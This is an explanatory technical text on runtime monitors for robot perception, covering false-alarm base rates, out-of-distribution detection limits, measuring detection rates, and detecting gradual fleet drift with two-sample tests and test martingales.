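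Counting by episode also matches what operators experience, since they respond to several flagged frames in a row as one alarm. A hazardous misperception that lasts two seconds is likewise one event. Suppose the monitors detect 90% of hazardous misperceptions and raise one false alarm per ten robot-hours. The fleet then has 0.9 true alarms and 100 false ones each day, so fewer than 1% of alarms are true. Detecting every hazardous misperception would barely change that share, but cutting false alarms to ten a day would raise it to 8%.

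Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. With two real intrusions and 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to alarms that were so often false. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* finds the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate is usually wrong when it sounds.

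### Requiring several frames in a row

A common remedy is to raise an alarm only when several consecutive frames exceed the threshold. If frames were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would fall to 0.001³, or one in a billion, for three frames in a row, and the example fleet would have about one false alarm a month.

That multiplication is wrong because whatever raises one score usually raises the next. Suppose that when sun glare or a strange shadow causes a high score, the next frame's score is also high 90% of the time. The fleet's 36,000 flagged frames a day then form 3,600 episodes that last ten frames on average. Of these, 81% last at least three frames, so requiring three flagged frames in a row leaves about 2,900 false alarms a day. Requiring ten in a row would still leave about 1,400.

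Multiplying can also fail when frames are independent, because all of them are compared with the same calibration scores. Bates and colleagues studied a standard test that combines evidence from many inputs as if these comparisons were independent. When there were three times as many new inputs as calibration scores, the test's false alarm rate was 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

It is safer to calibrate the combined rule itself. For three frames in a row, the team can use the lowest of the last three scores, which exceeds a threshold only if all three do. It then takes the highest value of this combined score in each nominal hour and ranks the hours as before. Those hours already include any glare that persists across frames. Other ways of combining frames include sliding windows and running sums. Koutsoukos uses both in monitors for autonomous vehicles in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled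 Cyber-Physical Systems*. The test martingales used to detect slow drift are related to these methods.

Requiring more consecutive frames delays the alarm. At ten frames a second, requiring three adds 0.2 seconds and requiring ten adds 0.9 seconds, which is most of the 1.2 seconds available to the car in the earlier braking example. A real failure whose score fluctuates around the threshold may never produce ten in a row.

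Uber's test car had a deliberate delay of this kind when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had made the car delay planned braking for one second to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The car alerted its safety driver during that second, but the driver began to brake only after the impact.

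### Why thresholds rise

Operators who receive 100 false alarms for each true one have good reason to ask for a higher threshold. Some methods set the threshold based on operators' workload. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) derives it from the number of alerts that staff can review, such as one a minute. This keeps the workload manageable, but the calculation does not account for what the monitor must catch.

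*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that stricter thresholds in daily checks for data drift substantially reduced false alarms in the three detectors it tested, but also made them less sensitive. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the example fleet's false alarms from 100 a day to ten and its detection rate from 90% to 50%. The share of alarms that are true rises from 0.9% to nearly 5%, and operators have about a tenth as many alarms to review. Over 100 days, missed hazardous misperceptions rise from ten to 50, but the operators' screen does not show misses, so every figure on it improves.

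Recalibration can also set the threshold too high if the nominal data include unnoticed failures. Suppose five of 99 supposedly nominal hours contain such failures and have the five highest scores. At α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, which is the lowest of those five. If the failure from that hour recurred with the same score, it would not raise an alarm.

A team can set a minimum detection rate and a maximum number of false alarms before it looks at any threshold. Sometimes no threshold meets both limits, and the team then needs a better anomaly score or a milder fallback. A robot that only slows down can tolerate far more false alarms than one that stops and calls a person.

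## Measuring what the monitor misses

Calibration limits false alarms but doesn't measure the detection rate. To estimate it, a team has to test the monitor on failures. It helps to know first which failures the monitor would miss however it was tuned.

### Changes that leave the score alone

Suppose a monitor accepts 99.9% of nominal frames. If it also accepts every frame the robot captures after some change, it raises no alarms, however often perception fails. For example, an operator might move the robot to a street where a hedge hides small children until the last moment, and each frame there may closely resemble frames from streets where nobody was hidden. The team could make the monitor accept fewer frames, but only by rejecting more nominal ones.

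A monitor that reads only images cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. The score s(x) depends only on the image x, so the chance of an alarm, P(s(x) > t) for a threshold t, depends only on p(x). During such a shift, that chance stays at the false-alarm rate, however many images the monitor sees.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that some changes in the inputs themselves are also undetectable. The result holds for any score computed from a single input, even if the designers know the nominal distribution exactly. It assumes only that different inputs can share a score, which is nearly always true when one number summarises millions of pixels. The proof groups the nominal inputs by score, then moves probability between inputs within each group while keeping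 the group's total the same. This changes the distribution of the inputs but not of the scores, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

Suppose the score is a frame's average brightness, and one nominal frame in 10,000 shows a child stepping out from behind a van. After a school opens nearby, one in 100 does, but the distribution of brightness stays the same, so the score cannot detect the change. A second score might, but the proof also applies to an alarm that combines both scores.

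Zhang and colleagues also show that every test makes errors if some of the new inputs could have occurred in nominal operation. They conclude that designers must state which changes a monitor is meant to detect. The theorem guarantees that undetectable changes exist, but it does not show that they are common or dangerous.

### Learning from nominal data alone

Designers rarely know the nominal distribution exactly, so they have to learn it from examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when this can work. It defines detection as learnable if, as the training set grows, the learned detector's expected error approaches the lowest expected error that any detector in its family can achieve. The rate of improvement must hold for every pair of nominal and OOD distributions under consideration.

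If every pair is allowed, including pairs that overlap, detection is not learnable for any family with a real choice between detectors. Even when overlap is ruled out, detection remains unlearnable if the family has limited flexibility (a finite "VC dimension", as ordinary neural networks usually have), can flag any given input, and includes detectors that accept unlimited numbers of inputs. This is because a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples give no way to tell whether a gap contains nominal inputs not yet seen or dangerous ones.

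A related theorem concerns how well a score ranks inputs. If d measures the flexibility of the available scores, and the scores can rank any chosen input as the most suspicious, learning fails without overlap once the number of possible inputs reaches

(28d + 14) log(14d + 7).

For d = 100 million, that is less than 100 billion. Even an 8 by 8 pixel greyscale patch has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible versions.

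Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection can be learned. If the nominal distribution comes from a finite list and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can perform close to the best possible both at accepting nominal data and at rejecting every allowed OOD distribution. This condition may hold when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

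### Whether the scores ask the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that feature distance and confidence scores measure how the network responds to an input, not whether the input came from a different distribution. A network trained only to separate known classes does not have to learn that difference.

In one test, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its features for dogs almost overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance rated dogs as more unusual than familiar images only 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Larger networks trained on 1,000 classes did better, but with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, scores based on logits still missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

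Li and colleagues then estimated the best result any feature-based score could achieve by giving a linear classifier labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor would not have. On a difficult set of unfamiliar classes, the classifier still fell more than five percentage points short of perfect ranking, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot. It too would need examples of the unfamiliar images.

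They also found that a model that fits familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. When they replaced the covariance matrix in a Mahalanobis-type model with a cruder one, the model fitted familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better. Testing a monitor on failures is therefore necessary even when it fits nominal data well.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give the best reply to the pessimistic theorems. They were answering Fang and colleagues, and wrote before Li and colleagues. They agree that ruling out overlap is not enough, and prove it under weaker conditions, but show that detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than some fixed distance τ from every nominal one. A detector can then follow the rule of accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a nominal example.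 It will never accept an OOD input, and its false alarms will become rarer as examples fill the nominal region. Smooth probability densities can also make detection learnable when there is no overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data have helpful properties like these.

Covering the nominal region takes at least 4 billion examples if it spans ten times τ in each of ten independent directions, and feature lists often have 500 numbers or more. The gap τ must also exist in whatever space the monitor measures. Dogs and cats look different in photographs, but the features in Li and colleagues' small network left no gap between them.

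The disagreement is therefore about whether dangerous inputs are far from nominal ones by the monitor's measure. The answer can differ for fog, a cracked lens and a child behind a hedge, so engineers have to test each one. The theorems also concern unfamiliar inputs, but a robot can dangerously misperceive a familiar one.

### Building a test

Real failures are the most valuable test cases and the hardest to find. A hazardous misperception that lasts two seconds takes up 20 of the example fleet's 36 million daily frames. Staff who labelled 10,000 random frames a day would find one such frame about every six months. They could search more efficiently by starting from collisions, remote operators' reports, or recordings on which a slower network's output differs from that of the robot's network. Each method finds some kinds of failure more easily than others, so the team should record how it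 found each case. The monitor's own alarms are the worst starting point, because they lead only to failures the monitor caught, and the measured detection rate would always be 100%.

Injected faults fill some of the gaps. Engineers can add blur, noise or missing pixels to recordings or simulations, and they know exactly when each fault began. This is harder on a physical robot. In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) found it difficult and potentially unsafe to add sensor or actuator noise to a real mobile robot. They suggest changing the surroundings instead, with sandy or oily floors or sheets of glass.

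The team should then keep entire kinds of failure out of the data used to develop the monitor. If half of the foggy recordings help engineers choose the score and the other half test it, the result shows how well the monitor recognises fog. To estimate how it would handle something new, the engineers develop it without any fog, test it on fog, and repeat this for every other kind of failure. Isaku and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated ship. They trained their monitor only on random manoeuvres and tested it on zigzags and turns as well, and its performance fell slightly. Their test held out kinds of normal movement but used the same anomalies, which were wind, waves and currents.

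Finally, the team runs each scenario twice, once with the monitor on and once with it off, and compares what the robot does. This normally requires a simulator, because nobody can repeat a near-collision exactly on a street.

### AUROC at low false-alarm rates

Researchers most often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal input. It equals the area under a plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose monitor A scores 90% of failures above every nominal frame and the other 10% below every nominal frame. Its AUROC is 0.90, and it can catch 90% of failures without a false alarm. Monitor B scores every failure above 95% of nominal frames and below the other 5%. Its AUROC is higher, at 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it catches no failures.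 The part of the plot at or below the example fleet's target of about 2.8 false alarms per million frames contributes less than 0.0003% of the total area.

The same reversal occurs in practice. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) compared five monitors on a simulated humanoid robot, using thresholds that gave false alarms in 0.5% of normal episodes.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
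| RAPT | 0.92 | 72% |
| LSTM-VAE | 0.77 | 38% |
| PatchAD | 0.73 | 16% |
| Isolation Forest | 0.69 | 34% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.67 | 34% |

PatchAD came third by AUROC but caught less than half as many anomalies as the two monitors below it.

Isaku and colleagues found a similar problem on their simulated mobile robot. Their monitor and a simpler one had almost the same AUROC, 96.5% and 96.6%. But when each caught 95% of anomalies, the simpler one raised false alarms on 12% of normal data and theirs on about 6%.

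AUROC also does not show whether the chosen threshold is good. On the simulated ship, the simpler monitor had an AUROC of 95.4%, and a well-placed threshold would have caught 95% of anomalies with false alarms on about 7% of normal data. With its actual threshold, its F1 score for anomalies was only 64%. F1 is high only when both the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct are high. It is more useful to report the detection rate and the number of false alarms per hour at the threshold the robot will use.

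### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Even a good detection rate does not show how much safer the robot becomes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of the whole system. Let S be the robot's average safety score and M its average score for getting its work done. Write f for the perception network alone, (f, m) for the network with its monitor, and f* for perfect perception. Then

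safety gain = S(f, m) − S(f),

residual hazard = S(f*) − S(f, m),

availability cost = M(f) − M(f, m).

The first two add up to S(f*) − S(f), the hazard that existed before anyone added the monitor.

In 100 days, the example fleet has about 100 hazardous misperceptions. Suppose the monitors detect 80 in time and the fallback works in 72 of those cases, but robots that stop on crossings after false alarms create five new dangerous situations. That leaves 28 of the original hazards plus the five new ones. If each dangerous situation scores −1, S is −100 without the monitors and −33 with them. The safety gain is 67 and the residual hazard is 33, even though the monitors detect 80% of the misperceptions. If the fleet has 100 false alarms a day and each stops a robot for two minutes, the availability cost is 200 of the fleet's 60,000 daily robot-minutes, or 0.3%.

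Guerin and colleagues tested a car's emergency braking in a simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera images with one of twelve effects, such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels. The monitor checked the contrast of each image and whether any bounding boxes had appeared implausibly suddenly. It seemed to perform well when judged frame by frame, removing about three quarters of the hazard and wrongly rejecting 6.5% of frames.

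The results were much worse when measured by accidents. Without the monitor, about eight of the 53 runs (15%) ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of these collisions but cut the car's driving time by 80%. The simulation exaggerates this loss because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm could eliminate most of a run's driving time. A fallback that only slowed the car would have lost less driving time.

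False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In a second test, a drone chose an emergency landing place from aerial images. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard measured across candidate landing places, but only about a third of the hazard measured at the place where the drone would finally land, because rejecting a safe place may leave the drone with no better option.

Salvi and colleagues used the same three measures to compare monitors for a camera-based car detector. The table below covers errors they classed as hazardous, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. The share of hazard removed is the safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

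| Monitor | Hazard removed | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules (their own) | 0% | 3% |

The neural network appears to be the safest, but it wrongly rejected 77% of images. A monitor that rejected 77% of images at random should remove about 77% of the hazard. Salvi and colleagues argue that their own monitor had little to gain because they had already restricted the detector to conditions in which it worked reliably. Even so, their monitor removed none of the remaining hazard, and it caused little disruption mainly because it seldom raised an alarm.

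These percentages also rest on very few errors, as the published figures imply only about 9 to 13 hazardous misses in a test of roughly 2,300 images. The total hazard should be the same for every monitor, since they all watched the same detector, but it varies by about half between the rows. The comparison is therefore too imprecise to rank monitors with similar results.

### The RAPT trial

Munn and colleagues also tested RAPT on a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1. Fifty times a second, RAPT reads the robot's body-state signals, such as joint positions and speeds. It does not use a camera. A network trained on normal movement in simulation predicts an expected value and spread for each signal, and RAPT scores how improbable the actual value is. It raises an alarm if any one signal's score, or the average score over all signals, is far higher than it ever was during calibration. A separate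 check detects signals outside their normal range.

The researchers calibrated the thresholds on three one-minute runs and then made 78 test runs. In 63 of them they introduced an anomaly, such as a push, a collision, an extra load, a motor failure, a delayed signal or sensor readings in the wrong order. RAPT and the range check together caught 56 of the 63, or 89%. RAPT alone caught 54, and no older monitor caught more than 18. The other 15 runs were normal and produced one false alarm, during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run.

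A sample of 63 leaves considerable uncertainty about the true rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it. For a measured share p in n independent trials, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 56/63 and n = 63, the detection rate is between about 79% and 94%. For one false alarm in 15 runs, the interval is about 1% to 30%. The simulation used a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per episode, and to show with 95% confidence that the real robot does better than that, the researchers would need 598 normal runs without a false alarm.

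A rate per run is also hard to apply to a robot that works all day. The normal runs lasted between one and ten minutes each, so the 15 runs totaled less than two and a half hours. One false alarm in that time suggests at least four in a ten-hour day, although a single event is weak evidence. Thirty hours without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the average is below one per ten hours.

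### How many catches are enough

To show with 95% confidence that its monitor catches at least 95% of failures, a team needs the monitor to catch 59 failures out of 59. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching all n failures would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If the team decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs 93 trials.

| Detection rate to show | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss |
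|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A team that sees a miss in its first 59 trials cannot keep adding trials until the result looks better, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. The trials must also be independent, and 59 frames of the same pedestrian in the same fog are closer to one trial than to 59.

The example fleet has one hazardous misperception a day, so collecting 59 would take about two months, even if staff found every one. A new perception release during that time could change both the errors and the scores, and the team would have to restart the count. To show 95% detection separately for five kinds of failure, the team would need 295 catches without a miss. Injecting faults makes samples this large practical, which is why most published detection rates depend on injected faults.

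### Staged and unforeseen failures

These intervals account only for sampling error among failures like those in the test. Testers stage failures they can imagine and safely reproduce, and they tend to make them strong enough that they clearly count as failures. An unforeseen failure may be weaker, develop more slowly or look like normal operation.

The mix of staged failures affects the measured detection rate even within one trial. PatchAD needs a long recording to give a score, and only 27 of the humanoid's runs were long enough. RAPT with its range check caught 75% of the anomalies on those runs, compared with 89% overall, so its detection rate on the shorter runs must have been higher. Many of the short runs had ended early because of a safety stop. A trial with more slow failures and fewer dramatic ones would have produced a lower detection rate for the same monitor.

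Knowing the test failures can also influence a monitor's design. RAPT learns only from normal movement, which gives it some protection against this, but Munn and colleagues chose among versions of it by how well they performed on faults injected in simulation. Several of those faults resemble the ones they later staged on the robot, so the detection rate on the robot may partly reflect choices that suited these faults.

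Li and colleagues found that such choices can carry over poorly. Using only the combinations of features that best exposed one set of unfamiliar images improved detection on that set but worsened it on others. In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A monitor trained on staged fog and blur may likewise recognise smoke but miss a pedestrian in an unusual wheelchair.

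Holding out whole kinds of failure makes the estimate more realistic, and the lowest detection rate among the held-out kinds is a better warning than the average. But the test still includes only kinds of failure that somebody thought of. Suppose 30% of the failures a robot meets in service are of kinds absent from the test, and the monitor catches 89% of the rest. Its overall detection rate could be from 62%, if it catches none of the unforeseen failures, to 92%, if it catches them all. More staged runs would make the 89% more precise but would not narrow that range.

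## Detecting gradual drift across a fleet

If the example fleet's lenses yellow a little each week, no single frame looks odd, but this week's frames as a group differ from those of six months ago. A team can detect this change by comparing recent data with *reference data*, a stored sample from a period when perception worked acceptably. The team can compare the images, the network's outputs or the network's errors, but only the errors show directly whether the change matters.

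### Two-sample tests

A *two-sample test* estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. These tests lose power when each observation contains thousands of numbers, as an image does. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton therefore compressed each image to a short list of numbers before testing. The class probabilities from the image classifier itself worked best overall, and a fleet already has these.

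They then run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class. If F(z) is the share of a sample in which that class's probability is at most z, the test measures the largest gap between the two samples:

D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_new(z)|.

With one test per class, ten classes require ten tests, so each test can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% to keep the overall rate at 5%. On small images of digits and everyday objects, this method detected 19% of artificial shifts from ten new images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. It detected about half of the large shifts from 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small shifts.

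Large samples cause the opposite problem, because the test can flag changes that don't affect detection. With n independent images in each sample, a test at the 0.5% level flags any gap above roughly 1.73√(2/n). If the example fleet keeps one frame per robot-hour, it has 7,000 a week, and the test flags a gap of about three percentage points. If it uses all 252 million frames, the test flags a gap of 0.015 points. No two weeks on real streets are that similar. The formula also no longer holds, because consecutive frames are too alike to count as independent. A lower autumn sun would set off the test even if the detector found as many people as before.

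Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in standard datasets. Their test flagged a difference between the official training and test data in a well-known set of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training data lean slightly to the right. It also flagged photographs of objects seen from a different side, although the classifier was just as accurate on them. To judge harm, they trained a second network to tell old images from new ones, labelled the images it rated most likely to be new, and checked the classifier's accuracy on those. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample.

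Repeating the test causes further false alarms. A team that runs a 5% test on 52 independent weeks has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the effect with a standard statistical bound set to be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within that limit when they checked it once, but soon exceeded it when they checked after each new observation. Dividing the 5% among all the weekly tests keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to at most 5%, but makes each test less sensitive.

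### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A *test martingale* lets a team check after every observation. It is a running total of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, designed one for robots that repeat similar trips:

1. Start with a total of 1.
2. After each trip, pick one image from it at random, and one from a set of reference images held back from training.
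3. Ask a small network, trained to tell older images from newer ones, which of the two is newer.
4. Multiply the total by 1.462 if the guess is right and by 0.538 if it is wrong.
5. Raise an alarm if the total reaches 100. Otherwise add the new image to the network's training data, update the network and continue.

If nothing has changed, the two images are interchangeable, and any network will be right half the time. The average multiplier is then (1.462 + 0.538)/2 = 1, which makes the bet fair. After n trips with S right guesses, the total is

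M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

Five trips might go as follows.

| Trip | Guess | Multiplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.462 | 1.46 |
| 2 | right | 1.462 | 2.14 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.538 | 1.15 |
| 4 | right | 1.462 | 1.68 |
| 5 | right | 1.462 | 2.46 |

Four right guesses out of five are weak evidence, and the total is still far from 100.

The limit of 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Imagine many fleets in which nothing has changed, where betting stops for each fleet once its total reaches 100. Because the bets are fair, the average total stays at 1. If a share q of the fleets reached 100, they would contribute at least 100q to the average, and no other fleet's total can be negative. So 100q is at most 1, and q is at most 1%. Statisticians call this result Ville's inequality.

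The alarm takes at least 13 trips to trigger, since 12 right guesses in a row bring the total only to about 95. A network that is right 80% of the time needs about 26 trips. If the network is right only 60% of the time, the total tends to shrink, because the break-even point with these multipliers is 62%. Smaller stakes would eventually detect the weaker drift but take longer to detect a strong one.

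If the example fleet follows ten signals in each of five districts, it has 50 streams. With a limit of 100 on each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 50 × 1%, or 50%. To keep the chance for the whole fleet at 1%, each stream may have only a 0.02% chance, so its limit must be 5,000. This works even if the streams are correlated. The delay grows by a smaller factor than the limit, because the total grows by multiplication. The alarm for the network that is right 80% of the time now takes about 47 trips instead of 26.

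### Trials with an aircraft and a docking robot

Luo and colleagues tested their method in a flight simulator, where an aircraft used a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. The reference images came from mornings and afternoons, and the new ones from progressively later in the evening. The method raised an alarm in all 100 trials, after 14.45 taxi runs on average. An older martingale that measured distances between raw images took an average of 161.18 runs and missed the change in 34 trials. When the researchers tilted the camera instead, the new method detected the change after 21.8 runs on average. Either change could make the aircraft leave the runway. In 300 trials without any change, there were two false alarms (0.67%).

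They also used a robot that floats on a smooth table and docks by looking at a printed target. After each docking, they covered a little more of the target with white strips to imitate chipped paint. The alarm came at the 21st docking, and the robot first failed at the 30th. This was a single demonstration, but it shows the kind of drift the method suits, which leaves time to act between the first signs and the failure.

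The method uses one image per trip because images from the same trip are too similar to count as separate evidence. Luo and colleagues suggest treating each robot in a fleet as a separate source of trips, which would speed up detection. But 100 robots in one rainstorm provide far less evidence of lasting drift than 100 robots on different days. The 1% guarantee also holds only when nothing has changed, and on a street the weather, traffic and daylight change all the time.

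An alarm alone doesn't show what to repair. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run one martingale on the camera images and another on the network's outputs. They expected a worn sensor to change mainly the images, and a new airport to change the outputs too, since the aircraft would follow different paths. Both martingales eventually raised an alarm in both cases, so the diagnosis depends on which did so first. With a noisy camera, the image martingale raised an alarm after 15.5 runs on average and the output martingale after 26.2. At a new airport, the output martingale was first, after 16.4 runs compared with 22.7 for the image martingale.

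The right diagnosis made a large difference. The table gives the network's squared error after each response. Before the change it was 0.17.

| Change | No repair | General retraining | Wrong repair | Matching repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The repair was a new sensor for the noisy camera and retraining that emphasised recent images for the new airport. Hindy and colleagues chose changes that their two monitors could distinguish, but a real fleet may have dirty lenses and a new district in the same week. The 1% false-alarm limit applies to each martingale separately. Hindy and colleagues leave combining correlated monitors to future work, though raising each alarm threshold, as in the 50-stream example, would already control the total false-alarm probability.

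### Adapting to mild change

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to avoid alarms about harmless changes. The method needs the right answers because it uses the size of the network's error as its score. For each new score, it computes p, roughly the share of reference scores that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet that errors have grown multiplies the total by 1.5 − p, so a p of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p of 0.9 by 0.6.

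A second martingale uses only the inputs. When it signals a change, WATCH starts giving more weight to the reference examples that resemble the new inputs. If night driving has become more common, for example, WATCH compares the new errors mainly with earlier errors at night. The main total stays low if the change in inputs explains the new errors. If it rises anyway, either the new inputs are too unfamiliar for the correction to work, or the right answers for the same inputs have changed. A rise in the main total without a signal from the second martingale points to concept shift, which a monitor without labels cannot detect.

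On three datasets covering medical costs, bicycle hire and superconductors, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 observations. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, described below, took 537 to 803 at the same false-alarm limit. In a test on photographs, slight brightening of fewer than half the images set off an ordinary martingale but not WATCH, while severe brightening of 70% of them set off both. *What Changed?* (2026) describes an independent re-implementation that detected strong drift after 34 to 51 observations, much faster than methods that compare blocks of data. None of these tests used a robot. Prinster and colleagues have corrected their proof, which lacked a condition needed to make successive bets independent, but the correction does not affect the version they tested.

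A long quiet period can delay any of these alarms. In Luo and colleagues' method, 100 trips with 50 right guesses reduce the total to about six millionths, and later evidence has to make up that loss before it can trigger an alarm. Prinster and colleagues therefore also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a new bet at every step and adds up the totals. With a limit of c, the average time to a false alarm is at least c steps. If each of the example fleet's 1,000 daily robot-hours supplies one step, a limit of 30,000 means an average of at least a month between false alarms. This guarantee is weaker than keeping the chance of ever having a false alarm to 1%, but it suits a fleet that will run for years.

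*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that many martingales rank each new score among all the scores so far, so scores from after a change enter the reference set and make later ones look normal. A fixed reference set avoids this but makes successive ranks depend on one another, as happens when many frames share one calibration set. Because of this dependence, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does not prove its false-alarm limit and instead checks it by experiment. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) obtains a proof by calculating the probability of each rank given the ranks before it.

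### Harmful and harmless drift

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a team should test for a rise in errors and ignore every other change. Their method uses labelled reference data to compute an upper limit U on the original error rate. As new labels arrive, it computes a lower limit L on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

L > U + ε,

where ε is the increase the team will tolerate. The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the team can check it as often as it likes. The labels may arrive late or in batches.

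In the experiments, moving handwritten digits sideways looked harmless to people but reduced the network's accuracy more than the other distortions did. With a network that outputs a set of possible classes, only the thickest of three fog levels consistently raised errors above the limit. A test of the images alone would probably have ranked these changes differently.

Luo and colleagues give the main argument for monitoring inputs as well as errors. As conditions drift, performance can stay steady and then collapse, as when a bolt slowly loosens and falls out. Other parts of the robot may also mask a detector's growing errors until they can no longer compensate for them. Monitoring inputs and monitoring errors are both justified, but they suit different decisions. A change in the inputs is a good reason to label more data from the affected robots, but withdrawing a release or closing a district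 normally requires evidence about errors.

An average over the whole deployment responds slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 2% for 30 weeks and then doubles, the average after ten more weeks is only 2.5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the true average would take 30 weeks from the change to reach the 3% limit. Starting a new test every month or so shortens the delay, provided the tests share the false-alarm allowance.

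### Estimating accuracy without labels

There are several methods for estimating the current error rate from unlabelled data. One of them, *importance weighting*, adjusts the reference results to the new mix of conditions. Suppose a detector missed 2% of objects by day and 10% at night, and 10% of the reference objects appeared at night. Its overall miss rate was 2.8%. If 40% of objects now appear at night, the estimated miss rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%.

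That calculation assumes the miss rate within each condition has stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimates commonly assume p(y|x) is unchanged. A slipped camera breaks this assumption. The calculation also fails for snow if the reference data contains none, because there are no snow results to reweight.

Another method uses the network's average confidence to estimate its accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) explains that the two should match in a well-calibrated network but often stop matching after a shift. Detectors also give no confidence score to objects they miss. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying only on evidence from the network being evaluated, and adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence.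 This helps only where the second model does not make the same mistakes.

The estimates are also too rough to detect small changes. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most of the better method's error-rate estimates were within ten percentage points of the true rate. Such estimates could reveal a collapse in performance, but a rise in missed objects from 2% to 4% is only a fifth of that margin.

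A small number of human labels can correct the error in a large number of machine labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) let a second model label most of the data and use human labels to measure its bias. Suppose that, according to a slower network's labels, the robot's detector missed 3.0% of 10,000 objects. On a separate random sample of 500 objects, the detector missed 4.0% according to human labels but 2.6% according to the slower network. The network's figure for the sample is 1.4 points too low, so adding 1.4 points to the original 3.0% gives a corrected estimate of 4.4%. A poor second model makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it.

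In a test on photographs with increasing noise, the true error passed the limit at step 600. A method that used one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step raised an alarm at about step 760. A method that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800, and a method without any labels raised none during the test. Adding unlabelled images to the true labels therefore cut the delay by about a fifth. The comparison allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm.

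### A labelling audit

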